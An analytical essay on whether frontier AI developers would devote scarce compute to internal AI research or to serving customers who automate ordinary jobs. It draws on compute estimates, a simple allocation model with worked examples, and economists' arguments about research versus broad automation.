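# Would AI developers automate ordinary jobs or keep their strongest systems for their own research?

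## The choice a developer faces

Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, need a very large number of specialised chips. They use the chips mainly to train new models and run the experiments behind them, to run their own AI workers, and to serve paying customers. The AI workers are copies of a model that write code, analyse results or generate data for the company's staff. A chip doing one of these jobs cannot do another at the same time. As AI systems become better at AI research, developers have to decide whether to sell the systems' labour to ordinary businesses or use the chips to build a better system. Some writers argue that the chips would be worth more to developers in research than in ordinary work. Others expect market demand, competition and the need for revenue to lead developers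 to move chips back to serving customers.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used capacity equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip), Google DeepMind about 1.58 million and Anthropic about 1.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips, so they can ease a shortage by renting more, but renting has become more expensive. By May 2026 the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% within the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

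It is less clear how freely a developer can move chips between uses on a given day. One reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk objected that research teams receive a computing budget in advance and queue enough experiments to keep their chips busy, so research and serving customers do not compete for chips hour by hour. A reader's comment is weak evidence, and even if it is right, the developer still has to choose between the two uses when it sets the budgets.

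### The terms of the choice

Compute is computing power for AI, supplied by chips and the software and data centres that make them usable. A thousand AI chips, or accelerators, running for a day supply 24,000 accelerator-hours of compute.

Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, using examples (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., *International AI Safety Report 2026*). OpenAI produced GPT-4.5 through a long training run. Inference runs the finished model to do work, such as summarizing a contract that a customer pastes in.

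The final training run is a small part of what it takes to build a model, so experiments should be counted too. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that a model writes) and other research.

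The distinction between training and inference doesn't separate research from work for customers either. An AI worker that debugs the developer's code is doing inference, and so is a model that writes training exercises for its successor. According to the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, the effects of rapid growth in inference depend crucially on whether the extra compute serves outside users or goes to the company's own training programme. AI workers that do research need chips for their experiments in addition to the chips they run on. In the hypothetical scenario of AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the leading company uses 5–10% of its compute to run its AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

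Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, as when Anthropic's engineers have Claude write code for the next Claude. External deployment makes a model available to customers, through a product such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface that other companies' software can call. Writers disagree on whether a model can be deployed both ways at once. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses the term internal only for systems available exclusively within the organisation that develops them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it carries out privileged tasks such as AI research, evaluating models or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, even if outsiders can use it too.

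The looser definition is better for a question about compute. Kwon and Casper's first example of internal deployment is Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic also sells. Chip time that Anthropic's staff use on it is unavailable to customers, regardless of who else has access to the tool.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. Had xAI kept those chips for its own research, it would have given up that rent as well as paying for electricity. A developer with its own chips also has a fourth option, which is to rent them to a rival.

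A developer should compare uses of compute by their marginal value, the value added by the last unit. Average value, the total divided by the number of units, can mislead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer that divides its compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research, and assumes that the value of customer service grows with the square root of the compute behind it. If model quality is held constant, 100 units of compute produce a value of √100 = 10, or 0.10 per unit on average, but a 101st unit adds only about 0.05. In general, if V = √C, the average value is V/C = 1/√C and the marginal value is dV/dC = 1/(2√C), so a developer that used the average would overestimate the value of giving customers another unit by a factor of two.

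Gan assumes a square root to express diminishing returns, and a different curve would give a different ratio. Gan also assumes diminishing returns in research, where quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. When returns diminish in both uses, a developer usually does best by dividing its compute so that the last unit is worth the same in each. People who disagree about how to split compute between research and ordinary work therefore mostly disagree about where that balance lies and how far it shifts once AI systems can do the research.

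### Three separate questions

Discussions of whether AI developers would automate ordinary jobs tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether a developer would use its next unit of compute for experiments, its AI workers or its customers. The second is whether it would offer its best model only to its own staff, to a few chosen organisations or to anyone who pays. The third, which most workers care about most, is whether anyone will automate their jobs with any model.

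A developer can keep its strongest model for its own research and still automate ordinary jobs. Suppose a developer trains a large model that only its own researchers can use. It then makes a smaller model by distillation, which trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher, and sells access to it at a low price. An insurance company uses the small model to sort and answer claims, and cuts its clerks from 100 to 40. Meanwhile, the developer puts 70 of every 100 chips it adds into research, so the next unit of compute most likely goes there. The developer could instead put 70 of those 100 chips into serving customers and keep its best model just as secret.

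One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a base model, hold it back and distil it into cheaper models for customers. The interviewee said that releasing the full model would be uneconomical and that rivals could train their own models on its outputs. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that a company can use a system internally before releasing it, or never release it.

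A developer could also sell its best model to everyone, devote most of its chips to serving it, and still automate few jobs, because its customers are slow to change how they work. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote at a machine-learning conference, argues that barriers outside the company will take decades to overcome: unreliable systems, the labour of connecting them to existing software, professional knowledge that nobody has written down, and regulation. Its main precedent is electricity, since factory owners took about 40 years to learn that they had to rearrange the whole factory around the new source of power. This precedent is better evidence that automation will start slowly than that it will take any particular number of years. The argument applies "unless and until" some discontinuity intervenes, such as recursive self-improvement,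 in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The keynote argues that even this would be unlikely to put everyone out of work, because the barriers outside the company would remain.

If one developer withdrew from the market altogether, other suppliers would remain. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that businesses could keep finding new uses for existing models even if companies stopped building stronger ones tomorrow. Automation of ordinary jobs could therefore continue without that developer, although weaker systems would presumably automate fewer jobs. Other suppliers may matter less in future, however. In a rough illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with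 20% of the world's AI compute between them and grow their stock a third faster than the world does each year. Within five years they would hold about 80%, and their decisions about research and customers would matter much more than they do now.

### Ordinary work, at the desk and away from it

Ordinary work is all paid work other than building AI, from accountancy to bricklaying. It includes low-wage jobs, whose tasks have little in common. Call-centre agents and data-entry clerks work at a screen, while cleaners, care assistants, warehouse pickers and kitchen staff do not.

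Whether a job is physical matters more here than its wage. A model running in a distant data centre can do desk work with no further equipment. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that most non-physical work had moved from paper to computers long before chatbots arrived. For physical work, inference can supply the control: Bengio and colleagues describe vision-language-action models, which take in images and written instructions and return motor commands. But somebody still has to build, buy and maintain the robot, so an extra accelerator-hour is of little use to a hotel that has no machine to make the beds.

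Higher wages for repetitive work such as assembly and welding also make robots more attractive to manufacturers, according to research on minimum wages by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others, described in Fortune (2026). Low pay gives workers some protection from being replaced by costly machines, though robots keep spreading. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics estimates that machines could threaten as many as one in five American jobs within ten to twenty years, particularly in transport, logistics and manufacturing, according to eWeek's *Economists Warn*. The estimate is a judgement about what machines could do, not a forecast of lost jobs.

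However, low-wage and well-paid jobs do not divide neatly into physical and mental work. The investment firm Apollo used an index published by Anthropic to identify 11 US occupations with high exposure to AI, including customer service representatives as well as programmers and financial analysts. Apollo counted about 5.8 million workers in these occupations, or 3.7% of the labour force, and called this a low estimate, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers* (Kneebone and Holmes, 2025) examined exposure by household income. A National Skills Coalition interview with Kneebone puts the number of highly exposed workers in lower-income households at more than 6 million. This exceeds Apollo's count for the whole workforce, so the two counts must use different definitions of high exposure. Living in a lower-income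 household is also not quite the same as having a low-wage job.

Exposure does not mean replacement either. In a model by the economists Freund and Mann, described by the Minneapolis Fed, wages rise on average in occupations that involve a lot of record processing and analysis, because automation frees workers' time for their other tasks.

### What evidence there can be

No controlled experiment can directly test what a developer would do with a very capable system. An experimenter would have to find a group of similar developers, give the system to some and withhold it from the rest, and compare how the two groups used their chips. Only a handful of companies work at this scale, they react to one another, and nobody has the power to assign them to groups. Uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with and without an AI model, can measure whether a model makes a researcher faster,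 but they don't test how a company would divide its chips once it knew the answer.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Company accounts and outside estimates of compute describe what developers have done with the models they have had so far, and the estimates have wide ranges. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Release decisions relate to access and only loosely to compute. Interviews and scenarios record what informed people expect. Growth models can trace the consequences of an assumption exactly, but the modeller has to choose the assumptions. Gan takes the numbers for the main scenario from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, because no measured values exist.

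Internal use is the hardest part to observe. Products on the market generate user reports, press coverage and independent tests, but, as Kwon and Casper stress, outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them about internal use. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting it. They suggest that developers publish the monthly average share of their internal inference that runs on internally deployed models. This would help, but it would leave out the compute used for experiments and for customers, so it would not show how a developer divides its whole stock of compute. Developers also have reasons to keep such figures private. The figures could reveal research strategy, and Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a large shift of compute towards internal use could push competitors to accelerate their own automated research.

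## The argument that research would crowd out ordinary work

The claim that a developer would leave ordinary work alone rests on the opportunity cost of serving customers, which its supporters think is very high. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Compute is scarce, so a developer cannot get as much as it could profitably use.
2. A capable AI system can do either AI research or ordinary work, and compute spent on one is unavailable for the other.
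3. A unit of compute is worth more to the developer in research than in ordinary work.
4. A lead in AI compounds, because a better system speeds up the research that produces the next one.
5. The developer therefore gives ordinary work little or no compute.

Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes most of this case in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He expects developers to use a shrinking share of their compute for customer inference, though he acknowledges that most people expect the opposite. He estimates that developers now use about 50% of their compute for research, 10% for the training runs that produce models and 40% for inference. If a megawatt of chips serving customers came to earn $60–70 million a year instead of $30–40 million, a developer could keep the same split and pay the extra profit to shareholders,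 or it could put more chips into building AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can do). Patel thinks that executives and boards would choose AGI "because it's way more profitable". He argues that developers serve so many customers only to pay for a larger training fleet.

An earlier version of the argument concerned OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Willison (2025) quotes the writer gwern, who held that much of the point of such a model was to generate training data for the next one, since every problem o1 solved could become a training example for its successor, o3. The same reasoning gives a developer grounds to wait before selling a new model, which is expensive to run. If further training and distillation will soon produce a better model that costs less to run, a developer that serves customers today is using its chips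 to produce answers that will be cheap in a few months.

In a January 2026 paper on regulation, Kwon and Casper describe the incentive behind the argument. They write that automating scarce expertise, including expertise in AI development, brings competitive advantages "too valuable to forego". The first company to reach transformative capabilities internally would gain compounding advantages in research productivity or operations, even if it had to accept greater security risks. They therefore warn that the most capable systems may stay inside the companies that build them. However, they do not discuss how a developer would divide its compute or what would happen to ordinary jobs. Some of their examples of internal use are not AI research, such as Elon Musk's plan for Grok, xAI's model, to read every post and watch every video on his social network. That would use a great deal of compute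 without advancing research or serving a customer who pays for the model.

### An illustrative model

A small model shows what the premises imply when they are put together. Let C be the developer's compute, R the part it uses for research and S the part it sells, so that R + S = C. Suppose that research is worth a·ln(R), where ln is the natural logarithm and a is a sum of money, and that each unit sold brings in p. The developer chooses R to maximise

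a·ln(R) + p·S.

One more unit of research adds a/R, which shrinks as R grows, while one more unit of sales adds p. The developer does best when these amounts are equal, at R = a/p.

With 100 units of compute, a price of $1 million a unit and a = $60 million, research gets 60 units and customers get 40. The table shows what happens when the numbers change.

| Case | Compute (C) | Value of research (a) | Price (p) | Research (R) | Sales (S) |
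|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | $60m | $1m | 60 | 40 |
| Compute doubles | 200 | $60m | $1m | 60 | 140 |
| Better AI also makes research four times as valuable | 200 | $240m | $1m | 200 | 0 |
| Better AI makes ordinary work four times as valuable too | 200 | $240m | $4m | 60 | 140 |
| Compute doubles again, with the price at $1m | 400 | $240m | $1m | 240 | 160 |

If the developer only gets more chips, all the new ones go to customers, because a sixty-first unit of research is worth slightly less than the $1 million a customer offers. Ordinary work loses its compute when a rises. At a = $240 million, the developer would like to use 240 units for research but has only 200, and the last of these is worth $240 million/200 = $1.2 million. This is the shadow price of compute, and because it exceeds what customers offer, the developer sells nothing until it has more than a/p =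 240 units.

The logarithm means that each doubling of research compute is worth the same amount, about 0.69a. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described returns of this kind in a February 2026 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said they would lead a developer to spend a substantial fraction of its compute on research, "not 5%, not 95%". He gave the example of a developer that spends $100 billion a year on compute, with half going to training and the other half supporting $150 billion of revenue. If the developer increased training to $70 billion, the model would be only a little better, and each extra dollar would be worth much less than the earlier ones.

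On his figures, a dollar of compute sold brings in $3, so an even split is best in the model if a is $150 billion. Moving another $20 billion into research would then add 150 × ln(70/50), or about $50 billion, and cost $60 billion in revenue. However, if a were $210 billion, the best split would be 70% research. Amodei and Patel could therefore agree that returns diminish and still expect very different splits, because they disagree about how much research is worth. The interviewer similarly told Amodei that diminishing returns on a "genius" could still be quite high.

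When compute alone doubles in the model, the share of it going to research falls from 60% to 30%, so a rising share would suggest that research had become more valuable relative to sales. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how much compute companies use for each purpose, and treats a shift from external deployment towards internal inference as a possible sign that AI is automating more of the research. Companies probably already have the data, since they have to plan their infrastructure, but sorting compute into consistent categories would be harder.

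### What sets the price of ordinary work

The price p is the amount in wages that a unit of compute saves an employer, multiplied by the captured share, the fraction of those savings that the developer receives as revenue. In the example, a unit might do work that would otherwise cost employers $4 million in wages, and the developer might receive a quarter of this, making p $1 million. If the unit could only do work that people would do for $2 million, p would be $500,000. Research would then use up to 120 units, more than the 100 available, so the developer would sell nothing. The developer would therefore stop supplying compute for low-wage work first, provided that such work needs as much compute per hour of labour saved as better-paid work does.

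So far, developers appear to capture a small share of the value. Patel says that most of it goes to users, and that the trading firm Jane Street makes far more from the AI output it buys than Anthropic makes in profit by selling it. (Jane Street also sponsors the podcast.) Peterson (2026) points out in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* that the profits from a new technology may go to companies that control what is needed to sell it, such as factories or distribution networks. Developers could capture more by charging for finished results, licensing what their systems discover or owning part of the businesses that use them. OpenAI has announced an ownership stake in Thrive Holdings. Such arrangements would raise p, making ordinary work a better use of compute.

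Capturing only a small share of a model's value gives a developer less reason to favour research than one might think. Research pays off mainly through sales of later models, and the developer will capture only part of their value too. If it receives a quarter of the value of every model it ever sells, a and p fall in the same proportion and a/p stays the same. A low share today favours research only if the share will be higher later or research brings rewards other than revenue.

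So far we have assumed that the price stays the same however much the developer sells. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), the price falls in a straight line as the firm sells more tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Selling t tokens brings in ωt·f(q) − δt², where q is the quality of the model, and ω and δ are constants. Selling one more token adds ω·f(q) − 2δt. This amount falls twice as fast as the price, because the firm has to lower the price of all its other tokens to sell one more.

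A price that falls as sales rise favours research. Suppose the price is $1.8 million minus $10,000 for every unit sold. A developer with 100 units and a = $60 million still sells 40 of them, now at $1.4 million each, because one more unit would add only $1 million in revenue. When its compute doubles to 200, it sells about 67 units and uses 133 for research. With a fixed price, it would have sold 140. A developer with many rivals barely moves the price by selling more, so it is closer to the fixed-price case. Amodei expects three or perhaps four large suppliers, which would put the industry somewhere between a single seller and the fixed-price case.

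### Scarcity, and the choice between uses

The premise that compute is scarce is fairly secure at present. Amodei says Anthropic spends relatively cautiously because he is unsure when the returns will arrive and because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company (Fortune, 2026). Developers also have to order compute long before they use it, and according to Patel, customers sign contracts for most data centres well before anyone builds them. He estimates that a megawatt of compute usually costs $10–15 million a year and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. A company with margins like these would rent much more compute if it could get the chips at the usual price.

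The argument depends on this premise, because a developer that could rent any amount of compute would never have to choose. If unlimited compute were available at $500,000 a unit, a developer with a = $60 million would rent 120 units for research and another unit for every customer willing to pay more than $500,000, so research would displace no customers. When compute is scarce, the developer has to choose between uses, but scarcity does not determine which use wins. Patel makes the same point about Meta and SpaceX, which have built large data centres without finding customers first. They can compare what the chips would earn in their own projects with what Anthropic or OpenAI would pay to rent them.

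A capable system can indeed do either research or ordinary work, but AI researchers also compete with experiments for compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives a very rough guess that a developer uses 60% of its compute for customers, 30% for training its next model and 10% for experiments. These figures from early 2025 put customers' share much higher than Patel's do. The article argues that a shortage of compute for experiments holds back research more than a shortage of researchers does. It concludes that a developer should run "zero copies" of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, because every copy would use chips that could be testing ideas the company already has.

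On that account, a system that could do everything a good AI researcher does might not affect customers' compute unless it made each unit of research compute more valuable, for example by choosing better experiments. So the argument depends mainly on the premise that research is worth more, and in particular on how much a rises as AI improves and how quickly the returns to research diminish.

### How the value of research grows with better AI

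Whether AI labour can replace experiments affects how quickly *a* rises. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily research compute and cognitive labour substitute for one another in AI research. In its baseline model, the two appeared to be strong substitutes, so plentiful AI labour could make up for a shortage of experiments. In a second model, which accounted for the growing compute needed for frontier experiments, they came out as strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution close to zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour adds nothing without more compute.

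The two results have different implications for customers. If labour and compute are substitutes, a developer can turn chips into useful research by running more AI workers, and *a* rises as the workers improve. If they are strong complements and experiments are already the bottleneck, more or cheaper AI workers leave *a* roughly unchanged, and only better ideas about what to test would raise it. The paper is presented as a first empirical estimate, and its conclusion reverses when one assumption changes, so it can support either side.

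*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a way to think about the premise that a lead compounds. In its model, stronger AI research capability raises later research productivity after a delay, and the increase is called the recursive gain. Part of the potential gain may be lost in generating, testing, training and deploying the next system. Frontier hardening makes further improvements less productive as capability advances. In the allocation model, the recursive gain raises *a* and frontier hardening lowers it. A developer that expects the gain to outweigh frontier hardening has a reason to do more research than today's value of *a* would justify, because research now also makes later research more productive.

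Better AI makes ordinary work more valuable as well. In the fourth case in the table, a and p both rise fourfold, and the developer divides its compute exactly as before. The crowding-out argument therefore holds only if research gains more from better AI than ordinary work does. Patel's own figures show how much p has already grown. He says OpenAI lost money serving GPT-4 on an earlier generation of Nvidia chips, whereas the newest models earn several times the cost of the compute they run on.

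Still, there are reasons to expect research to gain more than ordinary work, at least for a while. Kwon and Casper note that developers often use internal versions of their models that are trained to comply with any request, and that developers can let these models read the company's code and launch training runs. Customers get a more restricted model and are slower to put it to use. Amodei expects the advantage to be temporary. He thinks that once AI models are building the next models, they will speed up other work too, and the whole economy will move at about the same pace.

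In the podcast interview with Dylan Patel, the host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), imagined a developer with 20 gigawatts of compute, each gigawatt able to earn $100 billion a year from customers. Increasing the share of compute used for training from 60% to 70% would cost the developer $200 billion of revenue a year. If the value of research is a times the logarithm of its compute, this pays only if a exceeds $200 billion/ln(70/60), or about $1.3 trillion a year. Each doubling of research compute would then have to be worth about $900 billion a year. Dylan Patel replied that the effect on future earnings would justify the shift, though he conceded that companies do not do this calculation.

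### How quickly research returns diminish

Logarithmic returns diminish fairly sharply. If returns diminish more slowly, a much smaller improvement in AI is enough for research to take all the compute and leave none for customers. Suppose a developer has 200 units of compute, sells it at $1 million a unit and starts with 60 units in research. With logarithmic returns, research has to become 3.3 times as valuable before it takes all 200 units. If the value of research grows with the square root of compute, as research speed does in Gan's model, it only has to become 1.8 times as valuable.

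A researcher on Google's Gemini, quoted by Inference Magazine, guessed that the programme might be about five times faster with ten times the compute. On that guess, research speed would grow roughly with compute to the power of 0.7. If the value of research is proportional to its speed, research would have to become only 1.4 times as valuable to take all the compute. More generally, if its value grows with research compute R to the power e, it would have to become (200/60)^(1 − e) times as valuable. One researcher's guess is weak evidence for any particular exponent, and measured returns to research compute would be better.

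Gan's scenario, which covers the 18 months after AI first fully automates software engineering, shows how much the curve can matter. In that time, compute grows eightfold, and a given amount of research compute becomes ten times as productive. Gan sets the full-speed split in advance at 50% of compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, so the scenario does not show what a profit-seeking developer would choose.

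Applying the same growth rates to the allocation model, with the price held at $1 million, takes the developer from 100 units of compute and a = $60 million to 800 units and a = $600 million. With logarithmic returns, research takes 600 units at the end and customers get 200. Research's share rises from 60% to 75%, but customers still get five times as much compute as before. With square-root returns, the same starting allocation and the same improvement in AI lead to research taking all 800 units, so ordinary work stops.

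For workers, the amount of compute doing ordinary work matters more than its share of the total. Research could take most of a developer's new chips while the developer automated more jobs each year. In the logarithmic case, a reader who looked only at the research share might therefore wrongly conclude that customers were losing out.

### Keeping a lead over rivals

A developer might also withhold its strongest system for strategic reasons, even if selling the system's work paid better than research. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the best strategy depends on the size of a developer's lead. If one or two developers have a long lead, they should sell their models at a high markup. If several are nearly tied, they should sell products built on the models. The article describes OpenAI and Anthropic as having a narrow lead, and a developer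 in that position may do best to keep its newest model for itself and build products that competitors cannot build with older models.

The allocation model can include this motive. If rivals buy some of the best model's work or train their own models on it, and each unit sold therefore costs the developer d in lost advantage, the developer gains only p − d from each sale. Research then gets a/(p − d) units of compute. With 100 units of compute, a = $60 million and p = $1 million, a loss of $250,000 per unit sold raises research from 60 units to 80. A loss of $400,000 raises it to 100 and ends sales. Rivals can be large customers. Patel mentions a rumour that Meta, which trains its own models, once accounted for as much as 10% of Anthropic's business.

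However, this loss applies mainly to the newest model, and a developer could still sell an older or distilled one without helping its rivals much. Big Technology's strategy would also use compute for ordinary work, since a developer that keeps its model to build its own products must still run them for customers. Some of these products would automate office work that other companies' software had only assisted.

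Big Technology expects that the strategy would also probably destroy the revenue developers earn by letting other companies build on their models, which would be awkward for companies preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disavowed the idea in an interview, saying he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands" and that a concentration of power over AI was terrifying. His statement is a reason to doubt that OpenAI plans to do this now, but the company could still do it if its incentives change.

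Keeping a strategic lead takes compute from ordinary work most directly when the developer does it by speeding up research. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel asks why Anthropic would not keep its best model six months ahead of the one it sells, given safety concerns, regulation and the competitive advantage. As progress accelerates, six months would make a larger difference in capability. But he also observes that leading Chinese companies do not appear to be far behind, although most have only 100–200 megawatts of compute and he expects Anthropic to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If rivals can follow that closely with so much less compute, a developer that turned customers away to extend its lead might gain only a few months' advantage.

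## The argument that market demand would win

The argument against crowding out is that there is much more ordinary work than research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made it in 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They were responding to Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who all name faster research as a main benefit of AI. Erdil and Barnett argue that research and development (R&D) has contributed only a small part of past growth, and that the companies paying for it capture little of its value. They also think a system able to replace researchers could replace most other workers. They therefore expect most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work at every stage, even after AI can do everything a researcher does.

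### How much growth comes from research

Their calculation uses American figures for 1988 to 2022:

1. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year.
2. Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, grew by about 0.8% a year.
3. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points a year to R&D financed by private firms.
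4. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) estimated that government-funded R&D accounts for about a quarter of TFP growth, which adds another 0.2 points.
5. The total is 0.4 points, and 0.4/1.9 is 21%, which Erdil and Barnett round to 20%.

The arithmetic is right, but Fieldhouse and Mertens lowered the government's share to one fifth in a December 2025 revision. This reduces the government's contribution to 0.16 points and the total to about 19%, which doesn't change the conclusion. A more serious worry is that some of the growth credited to other causes, such as the spread of know-how between firms, originally came from research.

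Erdil and Barnett also compare elasticities, which measure how much output rises when one input rises by 1%. They put labour's elasticity at about 0.6 and estimate that R&D's is about a fifth of that, or 0.12. Doubling all labour would then raise output by 52% (2^0.6 = 1.52), while doubling R&D would raise it by only 9%. If R&D caused all TFP growth, as some economists assume, its elasticity would be about 0.3 and doubling it would raise output by 23%, still far less than doubling labour would.

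But doubling the whole workforce takes far more AI labour than doubling the research workforce. Erdil and Barnett say the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in R&D. If AI systems supplied labour worth 1% of the ordinary wage bill, using it in ordinary work would raise output by about 0.6%. Using it in research would enlarge the research workforce by 20% and eventually raise output by about 2.2%. Ordinary work yields the larger gain only when AI labour is plentiful. If AI supplied as much labour as all ordinary workers do now, output would rise by 52% if that labour went to ordinary work and 44% if it went to research.

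This comparison is rough and somewhat favors research, because the 0.12 also covers laboratories and equipment. Still, research can account for a small share of past growth and have a high return on the next dollar. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate returns of 140–210% on government research and conclude that the United States substantially underfunds it. When a developer decides how to use scarce compute, the return on the next unit matters more than research's share of past growth.

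### Whether AI could replace only researchers

AI research might be an exception to the national averages, because better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could then improve the software again. Erdil and Barnett think this feedback would have about an even chance of producing runaway progress if researchers' effort were the only input. They suspect that experiments matter too, because compute for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year.

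They offer American manufacturing as a guide, since the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital there is about 0.7. In a standard production function with equal weights on the two inputs, even unlimited labour could then raise output only about fivefold if capital stayed fixed. If research labour and compute combined in the same way, an explosion in software alone would soon stall. Erdil and Barnett call this evidence low-quality, and the first empirical estimate for AI research gave opposite results in two models.

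They also point out that programmers have automated much of the coding in research without dramatically speeding up science. Critics answered that coding tools have only recently become good, and that people were still the bottleneck. Scientists take decades to train, can concentrate for only a few hours a day and can hold only a few ideas in mind at once. Those limits remain until the scientists themselves are automated. If so, past automation is a poor guide to what would happen once AI could do the whole job.

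Erdil and Barnett's third claim is that research takes more than abstract reasoning. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, including only one of the five most important. The other eight require handling samples, using instruments or managing long projects. They argue that by the time AI could do all this, it could also do a large share of routine jobs, so widespread automation would come before the full automation of research.

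Medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers. One critic gave several reasons to expect AI research to be automated early, even compared with other desk jobs. AI researchers are expensive, so each AI copy that replaces one saves a lot. Mistakes matter less in research because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, while a surgeon has to be reliable every time. Regulators rarely require a human to do the research, and developers know the work well and have years of internal records to train on.

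Developers already use a lot of AI labour in research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000 a year per researcher. OpenAI gave up less than this if customers would not have bought all that work, but few employers would spend anything like it to assist a clerk. The same report supports Erdil and Barnett's point about breadth. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code to serve models, so they are some way from replacing a researcher.

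### Value to the economy and value to one developer

Some readers objected that curing diseases or solving energy problems would be worth more than any amount of office work. Barnett replied that technological progress depends on infrastructure, tools and the many workers who put an invention to use, as well as on R&D. He said his claim was that automating R&D alone would raise output by much less than automating labour broadly.

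Even if he is right, a single developer might choose differently, because it weighs its own revenue and competitive position, and neither has to match the value to the economy. Another critic argued that automating research in AI, chip design and weapons would increase a country's power more than broad automation would, even if broad automation did more for economic growth. The critic also argued that rivalry would push governments to automate research first. A developer worried about its rivals could reason the same way.

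Erdil and Barnett expect AI labs to make more money from agents that browse the internet and operate office software than from "Nobel Laureate"-level models that assist researchers in fields such as biology and medicine. This compares two products, but it leaves out developers' use of compute for research on their own next models, which is central to the crowding-out argument.

Their points about spillovers and skills are relevant to that choice. Suppose half the value of a developer's research leaks to rivals, who hire its staff or train on its models' outputs. In the starting case of the allocation model, the leak halves a, which cuts research from 60 units to 30 and raises sales from 40 to 70. If a system good enough to replace researchers can also do most other jobs, p rises along with a, and the split stays about the same.

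The opposing view is that ordinary automation wastes money that could go towards automating research. One critic imagined a company paying an AI researcher to automate one narrow task, when the same money could help create 100,000 artificial researchers who could automate 100,000 tasks. Investing in artificial researchers only works if they arrive soon enough and the company can cover its costs until then.

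### Wages, rent and customers

The market for ordinary work is very large. Workers receive roughly half of world output, which is a little over $100 trillion a year, so the world's wages total about $50 trillion. Erdil and Barnett put all private R&D spending by American companies at about $1 trillion a year, and AI research is only part of that. A developer that earned 1% of the world's wages would take in about $500 billion a year.

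The total is a poor guide to what the next unit of compute would earn, since much of the work is physical and employers keep part of the savings. A large market matters mainly because a developer can sell more without lowering its price as much. In the earlier example of a falling price, a developer with 200 units sold about 67. If the market were ten times as large, so that each sale lowered the price by $1,000 instead of $10,000, it would sell about 160.

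Developers also have to pay for their chips. On Dylan Patel's estimates, the 5 gigawatts of computing capacity he expects Anthropic to have by the end of 2026 would cost $50–75 billion a year. Without customers, a company with that much capacity would have to raise the whole sum from investors every year.

Having to cover rent from sales sets a minimum on how much a developer sells. The developer with 200 units of compute and a = $240 million would prefer to use everything for research, but if rent is $400,000 a unit, it owes $80 million and must sell 80 units to cover the bill, leaving 120 for research. Investors could pay part of the bill instead, and would have good reason to if they shared the developer's view of what research was worth. The need for revenue therefore limits a developer's research most when its investors are less optimistic than it is.

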